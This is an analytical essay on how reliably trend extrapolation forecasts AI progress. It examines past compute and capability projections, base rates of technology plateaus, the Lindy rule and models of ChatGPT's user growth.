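The selection of technologies probably makes the trends look more dependable than they were. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide whether a technology had improved, which someone forecasting in the middle of the series could not have known. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. AI charts may have the same bias, since people tend to chart a quantity after it has risen for years.

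The formula assumes that μ stays the same throughout the record and the forecast, so it doesn't allow for a trend break. If the growth rate changes next year, the resulting error grows with every further year, and neither term accounts for it. Farmer and Lafond note that errors can grow faster than τ² when μ drifts. Their data on 53 technologies do contain breaks, so the errors they observed include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that the breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary breaks, but it doesn't show how large a break in AI progress could be.

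Their data also suggest roughly how wide an interval for AI should be. For the five fastest-improving technologies (DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes), the typical yearly shock was equal to half a year to a year of average progress. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used a six-year record to project about four years ahead, with AI reaching a time horizon of one work-month in mid-2029. If AI time horizons were as erratic as the costs of those five technologies, the formula would give an 80% interval three to six and a half years wide (own calculation, with θ at zero). The interval Kwa and colleagues gave was about two years wide. Costs may be a poor guide to the volatility of AI capabilities, but the comparison supports their warning that a real forecast would have a larger error.

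Extending a trend in what drives progress, instead of a trend over time, doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to how many units manufacturers have made so far, while Moore's law relates it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. When two such methods agree on a date, they provide much less confirmation than two independent forecasts would.

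### OpenAI's chart of 2018

OpenAI's chart of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is old enough to check against what happened later. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, with a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI did not forecast a date. It said that past trends were not enough to show how long the growth would last, and that costs and physics would eventually limit it. But it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, because the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars and companies could afford far more.

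Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined what would happen if experiments kept growing that fast. It made what became one of the standard arguments that compute can't outpace Moore's law by a wide margin for many years, because spending would have to grow much faster than the economy.

The slowdown came almost at once. In early 2021, Alex Lyzhov pointed out in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that. A run on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

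*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then used data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000.

OpenAI's figure described the five years it covered well, but the following years poorly. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems from late 2012 to the end of 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months in their larger dataset, close to OpenAI's figure.

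Sevilla and colleagues think two trends overlapped. From late 2015, large companies began training a few models, starting with AlphaGo, on about 100 times as much compute as the existing trend implied. These models were at the end of OpenAI's chart, so fitting a single line through all the points made a one-time jump in budgets look like faster steady growth. Dividing the 300,000-fold increase by 100 to remove the jump leaves growth with a doubling time of 5.4 months (own calculation), close to the pace Sevilla and colleagues found. They are not confident that the large models form a separate group, and they chose its members partly by intuition.

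In their data, compute for the large models doubled about every ten months, but with only 16 models the interval runs from 8 to 17 months. Growth after 2018 was faster. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts it at 4.2 times a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), a doubling every 5.8 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, gives 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010.

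Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's trend had ended, but anyone who extended the stall he described would have greatly underestimated later growth. If the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once every three years, the largest run of 2025 would have used under 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 model is about 500 times that. The doubling time still depends on the starting point. It was about 8 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, and about 5.7 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4 (own calculations).

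### Epoch AI's projection for 2025

Epoch AI published a projection in 2022, based on the data of Sevilla and colleagues. It included the slowdown that Carey had argued for, with compute doubling every six months at first and growth then gradually returning to the older pace of one doubling about every 20 months. Nobody knew when the slowdown would begin, so Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths with different dates. It gave a weight of 75% to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18 years.

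The median projection for the largest model of 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^25, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known training run. That is about six times the median and nearly four times the top of the range. Such estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two to three in its 2018 chart. But even a third of the Grok 4 estimate would slightly exceed the projected range.

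The assumed slowdown explains only a small part of the miss, because it had hardly begun by 2025. Epoch AI combined a fast and a slow growth rate as

growth rate = fast^w × slow^(1 − w), where w = e^(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

Here t is the year of the forecast and R is the year around which growth slows. If R is 2030, the weight w is still 0.93 in 2025. By then annual growth has fallen from a factor of 4 to about 3.6, which lowers the 2025 projection by a factor of about 1.4 (own calculation).

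Two other differences could explain most of the rest. First, Epoch AI gave a figure for 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. If the figure is for the start of the year, six more months of growth add a factor of about two. Second, Epoch AI later found that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, not fourfold. Over three and a half years, that adds another factor of 2.2. Together the three factors come to about six. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because it assumes the starting level is correct, and an error there would change how much each factor explains.

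The range was also lopsided, running from just over a quarter of the median to less than twice the median. This is because the simulations included a slowdown at an uncertain date but no possible speed-up. Any projection that allows for trend breaks in only one direction will have a range skewed in that direction.

Epoch AI's range widens quickly with distance. Its top is 6 times its bottom in 2025 and nearly 600 times its bottom in 2030. Even so, Grok 4 reached the bottom of the 2030 range five years early. A sixfold miss is less than three doublings, and Epoch AI's median would take about a year and a half to grow from its 2025 value to Grok 4's level (own calculation).

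### Biological Anchors

Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report placed transformative AI around the 2050s. We can't check that date yet, but we can check the growth rates behind it.

Cotra forecast the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI show 10.7-fold growth. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she underestimated algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. The later estimate is 200%, which means that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

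This is an error of only three months in the doubling time (6.5 months compared with 3.5). But GPT-3 was around twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, from her thresholds, so the error adds up to ten years (own calculation). When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 update of the model by Tom Davidson, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation six leading models from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet. The last one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace for transformative models because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and improve it in the same way.

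Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain. Most of the error came from the image-recognition figure, and Cotra's adjustment added about a third of the total error on a logarithmic scale (own calculation).

She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Most of her work went into the thresholds, which ranged over more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible threshold hardly changes the result. A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the actual pace, while the error in the growth rate shifted it by about ten years.

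The model also understated the uncertainty in the date. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected at the time that she had entered the growth rates as single numbers, so doubts about them did not widen the final distribution. The critic was right about that, but he expected the correction to move the date later because he thought hardware prices would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed and algorithmic progress might also disappoint. A reader replied that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely. Cotra's model assigned a probability of less than 10% to timelines as short as those now typical.

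### METR's line and AI 2027

METR's March 2025 chart already allows a first check. By May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a line with a doubling time of 207 days would have reached about 4 hours. The model's lower bound was 16 hours, two doublings higher, so it arrived at least 14 months ahead of the line (own calculation). Part of the difference comes from METR's change of task suite. The date that Kwa and colleagues projected for tasks that take a work-month is still well in the future, and may still prove right if progress slows.

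Nobody can score *AI 2027* on its main event yet. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by its publisher, the AI Futures Project, that AI systems need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they seriously speed up their own improvement. The number could look quite different on METR's chart, the article adds. Suppose that it doesn't, and that the range is three weeks to three months of work, or 120 to 500 hours. Counting from 16 hours in May 2026 gives these dates (own calculation):

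| Doubling time | 120 hours | 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 131 days | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 207 days | End of 2027 | Early 2029 |

The whole range falls within the year in the scenario's title on the fastest line, most of it does on the middle line, and almost none does on the slowest. Naam's data on work inside OpenAI and Google suggest a later date, because agents there complete much shorter tasks than the scenario implied. But his comparison can't separate two possible errors. The scenario may have predicted progress that was too fast, or it may have been roughly right about benchmarks but wrong about how well benchmark results carry over to real work.

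### Why these cases don't give an error rate

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions, so a reader can't correct an AI projection just by adding or subtracting a few years. Of five projections, OpenAI's trend was too fast. Epoch AI's projection, Cotra's growth rate and METR's line were too slow, and the S-curve with a ceiling near 200 minutes was too low. These five results aren't enough to conclude that forecasters usually underestimate AI, because if errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, at least four out of five would be too low about 19% of the time.

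The errors aren't independent either. Three of the five projections concern computing power over overlapping years, and the other two use METR's time horizons. A single surge in investment after 2020 could make several of them too low. Epoch AI also supplied much of the data used to judge the compute projections, including its own.

These cases are famous, some of them because they failed. Wrong forecasts make more interesting articles than forecasts that came out about right, and most extrapolations probably never get reviewed. Choosing the cases afterwards also makes it possible to choose how to measure their error. For example, Epoch AI's projection was off by a factor of six in compute but by little more than a year in time, and Cotra's looks impressive on spending but poor on algorithms.

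A usable error rate would need a list of projections drawn up before the outcomes were known and scored by one rule. Farmer and Lafond came close by making every forecast their data allowed, which is unusual in this field. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolate technological trends and read 327 articles in full. Only 25 met their criteria, which included testing the forecasts on data held back from the fit. AI forecasters can run the same test on their own charts by fitting the curve to the first half of the points and publishing how far it missed the second half.

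## How often technology trends slow, stop or speed up

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors assumes that a trend keeps its average growth rate. A forecaster can judge how likely that is by counting how often similar trends changed in the past. The share that changed is called the base rate, and the set of trends counted is called the reference class.

The count depends on which event the forecaster has in mind. People often use "reversal" loosely for several of these:

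- In a slowdown, the quantity keeps growing, but at a lastingly lower rate.
- In a plateau, it stops improving.
- In a strict reversal, it falls.
- In an acceleration, it grows at a lastingly higher rate.

If the doubling time of METR's time horizons lengthened from four months to seven, AI would reach a one-month horizon less than a year later than it would with a four-month doubling time. A plateau would delay that horizon for as long as the plateau lasted. Unlike charts of prices, revenue or yearly sales, a chart of the best model so far can't show a strict reversal, because a record stands until someone beats it.

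### Plateaus in eleven technologies

*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covers eleven series on the performance of technologies. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

The land speed record stalled for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors rose from 1920 to 1940 and then stayed flat for the remaining 30 years of data. Lasers raised the record intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, doubling it about every six months (own calculation). Progress then stopped in 1976 and didn't resume for 19 years. So a technology can improve about as fast as METR's time horizons have, for twice as long, and still stop abruptly.

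The periods of progress add up to about 460 years. Progress stopped 18 times in those years, or once every 26 years on average. If stops occur at a constant rate, the chance of one within any two years is 7% (own calculation).

This figure is rough because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. The rate is probably too high for technologies in general, since AI Impacts was looking for examples of progress stopping and series that never stopped had little chance of inclusion. On the other hand, the collection might have missed shorter stalls. Its shortest plateau lasted five years, so a stall like the one in the largest AI training runs after 2018, which lasted about three, might not have been included.

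Some plateaus may also have lasted longer than the data show, because tractors, steam power plants and the altitude record for crewed flight were all still on a plateau when their series ended. Similarly, a series that begins in the middle of a rise makes the period of progress look shorter than it was. The two "plateaus" in the energy of particle accelerators were only marked slowdowns.

AI Impacts suggests that some trends plateaued because they reached physical limits or because engineers had already perfected the designs. Other suggested causes have little to do with technology. Cheaper fuel reduces the incentive to build efficient tractors, and several plateaus occurred during the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

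### Sudden jumps and faster growth

AI Impacts studied upward breaks separately in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It calculated how many years early each new data point came, compared with the past trend. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 and is 95 years early.

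The study covers 38 trends, though Katja Grace's summary for AI Impacts (Grace 2020) also gives the number as 37. Ten events clearly put a trend at least 100 years ahead of its earlier pace. One was the first nuclear weapon, in 1945. Over about a thousand years, the strongest explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the nuclear weapon raised that to about 4,500 times. Another was the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was around four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner.

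Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump of this size. Each trend averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, which implies a 0.2% chance of one in any two years. AI Impacts calls its rates a loose upper bound because its researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps.

Lasting changes of pace were more common. At a glance, Grace found a relatively sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year after that. Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but says someone should check this before relying on it.

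Several technologies appear in both of the group's collections, and their histories give less support for extrapolating a recent acceleration. The maximum temperature at which a material can superconduct jumped in 1987, then plateaued for 27 years from 1988. The George Washington Bridge set a far longer record span in 1931, but the record stalled for 45 years from 1937. Jet-propelled cars increased the yearly gain in the land speed record from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour shortly before the record plateaued in 1970. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a long plateau can come soon after a jump and a period of fast progress.

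Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### When one measure breaks and another continues

Whether a trend broke can depend on which quantity the chart plots. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the clock speed of processors (cycles per second) grew exponentially until 2004, then left the trend for physical reasons. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially because manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip. Computations per dollar also stayed on their exponential trend.

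A forecaster counting broken trends could therefore record a break in 2004 or no break. Trends in narrow measures tend to break more often, because engineers who reach a limit in one design can switch to another. METR's time horizon is a broad measure, because it doesn't depend on how a model completes a task. Growth in the size of training runs could slow while horizons kept rising, if developers found other ways to improve their models.

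Growth in computer memory capacity slowed gradually, without a plateau. The capacity of DRAM chips, the main working memory of computers, doubled every 18 months for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once.

The cost of storing a gigabyte on a hard disk had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. The trend then reversed, and prices rose for a while. A forecaster could not have predicted the floods from the earlier price data.

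### Fast growth in national economies

Economic growth has a much larger record than any single technology. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) used that record to examine whether China and India would keep growing fast. It found that growth in income per person in one decade only weakly predicts growth in the next, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 between neighboring decades. On its estimates, a country that outgrows the average by four percentage points in one decade will outgrow it by little more than one point in the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

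The economists also list 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth and two, in South Korea and China, by faster growth. The other seven were still running when the data ended.

Those 28 episodes add up to 313 years, and 21 of them ended in that time, or one every 15 years. If that rate were constant, an episode would have a 13% chance of ending within two years (own calculation). The true risk is probably higher, because the method for dating episodes can't detect any shorter than eight years, such as a boom that collapsed after four.

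Extrapolation worked well where growth was already near the average. Denmark's income per person grew by 1.9% a year from 1890 to 1916. Extending that rate for another 94 years would have predicted the 2010 level to within about 1%. By contrast, Brazil grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

Pritchett and Summers could measure how far a country was from the mean because they had data on up to 142 countries. No comparable set of AI fields exists, so nobody knows what growth rate AI would regress to. The nearest substitute is AI's own longer history, in which time horizons doubled about every seven months. This slower rate is a reason to be wary of extending METR's 89-day doubling time.

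### Alexander's argument for the Lindy rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, set out in May 2026 what to assume about AI if none of these comparisons seems close enough. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing grows forever, because every process eventually meets a physical or practical limit.
2. This doesn't tell anyone when growth will end, and forecasters have often expected the end too early.
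3. The best way to date the end is to understand what drives the growth. An engineer could have worked out that ramjet aircraft reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist that no country would pay for something faster.
4. Someone without that understanding should use the Lindy rule, which assumes that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted.
5. AI's era of rapid scaling began around 2019, so after seven years it should last about another seven.

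Alexander concludes that people who say AI will never reach some worrying level have to show their model of what drives progress or explain why they reject the Lindy rule.

The plateaus in AI Impacts' collection support the first step, and few people would dispute the third. The argument depends mostly on the Lindy rule, which Alexander illustrates with a geyser. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour seems likely, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving just before the next eruption would be an extraordinary coincidence.

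The rule also counts against confident long-range extrapolation. It gives a seven-year-old trend only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years (own calculation).

### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander puts the chance that the trend lasts less than two more years at 22%. For a trend of age a, the rule's formula is

chance of a break within x years = x / (a + x)

With a = 7 and x = 2, the result is 2/9, or 22%. When x equals a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age.

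The formula assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are far more common than in a bell curve. Alexander says he doesn't know what that means in the case of AI. He also describes the rule in two ways, once as an average and once as a median. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that these are different rules. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, discusses a family of distributions that lead to a more general formula:

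chance of a break within x years = 1 − (a / (a + x))^α

The chance is 22% if the median remaining life equals the age (α = 1), and 40% if the mean remaining life does (α = 2). Ord also describes a mechanism with α = 0.5, in which an entity's robustness drifts randomly and its life ends when robustness falls too low. That gives 12% (own calculations). The rule "about as long again" is therefore too vague to give a single number.

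Ord's work also explains why the rule might hold even for a trend whose chance of breaking isn't falling. Suppose a trend has the same chance of breaking every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, so a forecaster should expect it to last longer. If every rate from zero up to some maximum seems equally likely at the start, the forecast approaches the formula with α = 1.

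A forecaster who knows how often trends of this kind break learns nothing more from a trend's age. If such trends break at a constant rate, averaging once every 20 years, the chance of a break in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/20), or about 10%, whether the trend began last year or in 1950. This assumed rate is between the rate for AI Impacts' plateaus and the rate for the growth episodes.

### What the rule leaves out

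The physicist Carlton Caves criticized the same formula when the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed it as a universal method. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) applies it to a woman on her 50th birthday and gets a one-in-three chance that she will live past 150, which is absurd given what we know about human lifespans. Ord likewise notes that Gott's derivation depends on knowing nothing about a thing except its present age. Forecasters do know something about AI, such as what data centers cost, and Alexander recommends the rule only for people who set all such knowledge aside.

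Gott tested his method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his article appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But the method isn't precise. Its intervals put something's remaining life between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age, so a trend that has lasted seven years could last anywhere from about nine more weeks to 273 more years.

The rule also assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its life. But people tend to chart a trend once it is impressive, and to ask when it will end after it becomes alarming. If that tends to happen late in a trend's life, the formula will overestimate how much longer the trend will last.

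AI Impacts' dates allow a small test of the Lindy rule for technology trends. About 21 of its periods of progress reached the age of seven years, and two of these stopped before the age of nine. The rule predicts four or five. Sixteen periods reached the age of ten and have a known outcome by twenty. Eleven of these stopped in between, compared with the eight that the rule predicts (own calculations, counting the slowdowns in particle accelerators as stops). Early stops were rarer than predicted and later ones more common, though both differences could be due to chance. The data don't support the idea that trends become less likely to stop as they age.

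### When did the AI trend begin?

Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. He counts from 2019, but AI progress seems to have sped up in early 2024, on the evidence discussed above. Counting from April 2024, the trend was two years and eight months old in December 2026. The formula then gives a 43% chance of a break within two years, about twice his figure.

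The right starting date depends on the event. For a plateau, the count can still start in 2019, because AI progress has not stopped since then. For any change in the growth rate, including a return to the earlier pace, the count must start in 2024, when progress sped up. The 43% figure covers changes in both directions, so it is the combined chance of a slowdown, a plateau or a further acceleration.

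### Years or doublings

A trend's age can also be measured in doublings instead of years. Ord points out that a version of the rule can apply to quantities other than time. The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is 14.8 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds. The table compares the two measures of age, assuming a 2019 start, α = 1 and a doubling time of 131 days (own calculations).

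| Threshold | Chance of a break first, counting years | Chance of a break first, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 15% | 19% |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 26% | 32% |
| 125 work-years | 42% | 48% |

If growth had been perfectly steady, both ways of measuring time would give the same result. The results differ because doublings now come faster than their average pace since 2019, so more of them fit into the next few years.

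AI growth could end because it uses something up or because of an outside event, such as a war or a new law. The first risk is better measured per doubling, because a developer that keeps doubling its spending has only so many doublings left before it runs out of investors' money, however quickly they happen. The second is better measured per year, because outside events are no more likely in a year when progress is fast.

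### Forecasters who expected the turn too early

Besides the S-curve fitted to METR's data, Alexander gives two examples of forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon, one about solar power and the other about birth rates.

The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart of them by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly flat. The main scenario of its 2018 outlook even projected a decline to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The industry group SolarPower Europe puts installations in 2025 at 664 GW, more than seven times as much, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly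 established* (2026).

Alexander's third case is the United Nations' forecasts for countries with falling birth rates. The UN has repeatedly predicted that the decline would level off, but the rates kept falling. He adds that South Korea's rate may have leveled off last year.

The trend in solar power now seems to have turned as well. Growth in yearly additions had already dropped from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, so Alexander's description of solar growing at the same rate every year was out of date. SolarPower Europe expects additions to shrink by 8% in 2026, the first fall in over 20 years. GlobalData also expects a fall, but counts it as the first since 2018. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) attributes the fall to policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan, and forecasts a recovery from 2027.

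This time some forecasters were too late in predicting a solar slowdown. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of solar installations in 2026. It later cut that forecast to 584 GW (pv magazine, *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026), and at the end of November 2026 to 556 GW (Joule Post, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*, 2026). The IEA did better, predicting in October 2025 that a record year would be followed by slightly lower installations from 2026 to 2028 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025).

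The fall is a strict reversal on a chart of yearly solar additions but only a slowdown on a chart of total capacity. Total capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, so adding 556 GW still means growth of nearly a fifth (own calculation).

Alexander chose his three cases because the forecasters were wrong. The IEA projects many other quantities. A study of all its annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewable energy, especially solar, were mostly far too low. Someone who judged the IEA by its energy demand projections would have a much better opinion of it.

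Forecasts that missed a turn are just as easy to find. In 2002 the chip industry's own roadmap projected rapid growth in clock speed up to 2016, and Kurzweil reproduced the projection in *The Singularity Is Near*, although the trend broke in 2004. In his 1961 economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the US economy by the 1980s. Pritchett and Summers blame many of the great economic forecasting errors of the past half century on extending recent growth too far. Alexander's examples show that a forecaster can't date the end of a trend just by feeling that it has gone on long enough, but they don't show whether forecasters more often call the end too early or too late.

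### Which base rates are defensible

The table shows the chance of a break under each assumption, in December 2026 for the trend that starts in 2024 and at age seven for the trend that starts in 2019 (own calculations).

| Assumption | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One stop in 26 years (AI Impacts' plateaus) | 7% | 17% |
| One break in 20 years | 10% | 22% |
| One end in 15 years (national growth above 6%) | 13% | 28% |
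| Lindy rule from 2019, median version | 22% | 42% |
| Lindy rule from 2019, mean version | 40% | 66% |
| Lindy rule from April 2024, median version | 43% | 65% |

None of these reference classes closely matches AI. Bridges and tractors improved far more slowly, and few of the technologies in AI Impacts' collection attracted investment on a similar scale. Like AI, fast-growing economies depend on unusually high growth that has to be financed every year. But an economy can't double every few months, and a single breakthrough rarely changes its course. AI's own record is the closest match, but it contains only one apparent change of pace.

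A defensible estimate of the chance that AI progress plateaus in the next two years is about 7% to 22%. The low end comes from treating AI like the technologies in AI Impacts' collection, and the high end comes from applying the Lindy rule from 2019. The estimate could be lower because of how AI Impacts selected its cases, or higher under the mean version of the Lindy rule, though that version's assumption is no better supported than the median version's.

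The probability of any lasting change of pace is about 10% to 43%. Most of that probability should be assigned to a slowdown if AI resembles the growth episodes, 19 of which ended in slower growth and two in faster growth. Technology records give more reason to expect an acceleration, but Grace's count of 15 trends out of 38 can't be turned into a yearly rate because it covers histories of very different lengths. A strict reversal is impossible on a chart of record performance but possible on a chart of yearly amounts, as recently happened with solar power.

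## Reading charts of users, revenue and business adoption

Some forecasters chart how many people use AI, or how much they pay for it, instead of how well it does on tests. The number of users can't exceed the world's population of about eight billion, and revenue can't exceed what buyers can spend. Companies and statistical agencies sometimes change what they count, with or without a visible break in the line. Users and revenue can also fall, as yearly solar installations are now doing.

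If a quantity has a known ceiling, a reader can calculate the latest date by which its growth must slow. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, 1.5 times as many as a year earlier. At that pace it would reach eight billion, roughly the world's population, in mid-2031 (own calculation), so the exponential growth must end before then. It will probably end much earlier, since no product reaches everyone, but the population figure doesn't show how much earlier.

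### The Bass model of adoption

The standard model of how a new product spreads comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. It assumes that some people adopt a product independently and others imitate those who already have it:

new adopters in a period = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here m is the number of people who will ever adopt and N is the number who have adopted so far, so m − N have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that one of the remaining people adopts independently. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much a remaining person's chance of adopting rises with the share who have already adopted.

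Suppose m is 100 million, p is 0.03 and q is 0.4 a year. About 3 million people adopt in the first year. The pace is 11.5 million a year once 50 million have the product, and it falls to 3.9 million a year at 90 million because few people are left to adopt. If p is zero, the model is the logistic curve of the earlier sections, with q as its early growth rate.

Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling, m, from the data, and early data are a poor guide to it. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted that the ceilings estimated in published studies were often close to the number of people who had already adopted. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step, and found that the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% with each 10% rise in adoption. At this rate, the estimate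 rises by more than 40% when adoption doubles (own calculation).

They found the same drift in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model isn't the only cause. Early data contain too little information to separate p, q and m. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high. The bias is worse when the data are noisier, there are fewer points, or the product is further from its ceiling. Making the model more flexible increased the drift for the six innovations they tried it on.

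A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can also drift the opposite way, depending on how skewed the adoption curve is. A forecaster therefore can't correct an early estimate of the ceiling just by adding 20%.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the weekly user counts that OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT since 2023. Three of them are about six months apart: 400 million in February 2025, 700 million around the start of August 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. Exactly one logistic curve passes through all three, and it levels off at 1.02 billion (own calculation), 13% above the last figure.

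ChatGPT's user growth seemed to follow the projected curve for a while, but OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the delay the first real sign that the company was falling behind its own forecasts. Growth then sped up. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

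| Period | Weekly users | Growth at a yearly rate (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| End of March to early October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 2.5 times |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 1.35 times |
| February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 1.2 times |
| Two months to late September 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | 3 times |

Even the growth rate in the first row depends on how the months are counted. Counting March to October as seven months gives 2.2 times a year, while the actual gap of just over six months gives 2.5. Over the whole year from October 2025 to September 2026, growth was 1.5 times, which is a fair average, though no period within that year grew at that rate.

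Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI again gave a figure of more than 1.2 billion users. If ChatGPT had kept adding 100 million users a month, it would have had about 1.4 billion by then. Growth has therefore slowed again, but outsiders can't tell by how much, because OpenAI announces round numbers on dates it chooses.

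OpenAI has also switched between reporting weekly and monthly users. In June 2026 it announced a billion monthly users, a count that includes people who open ChatGPT only once or twice a month. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users that November. A chart that joins those two points shows no growth over those ten months.

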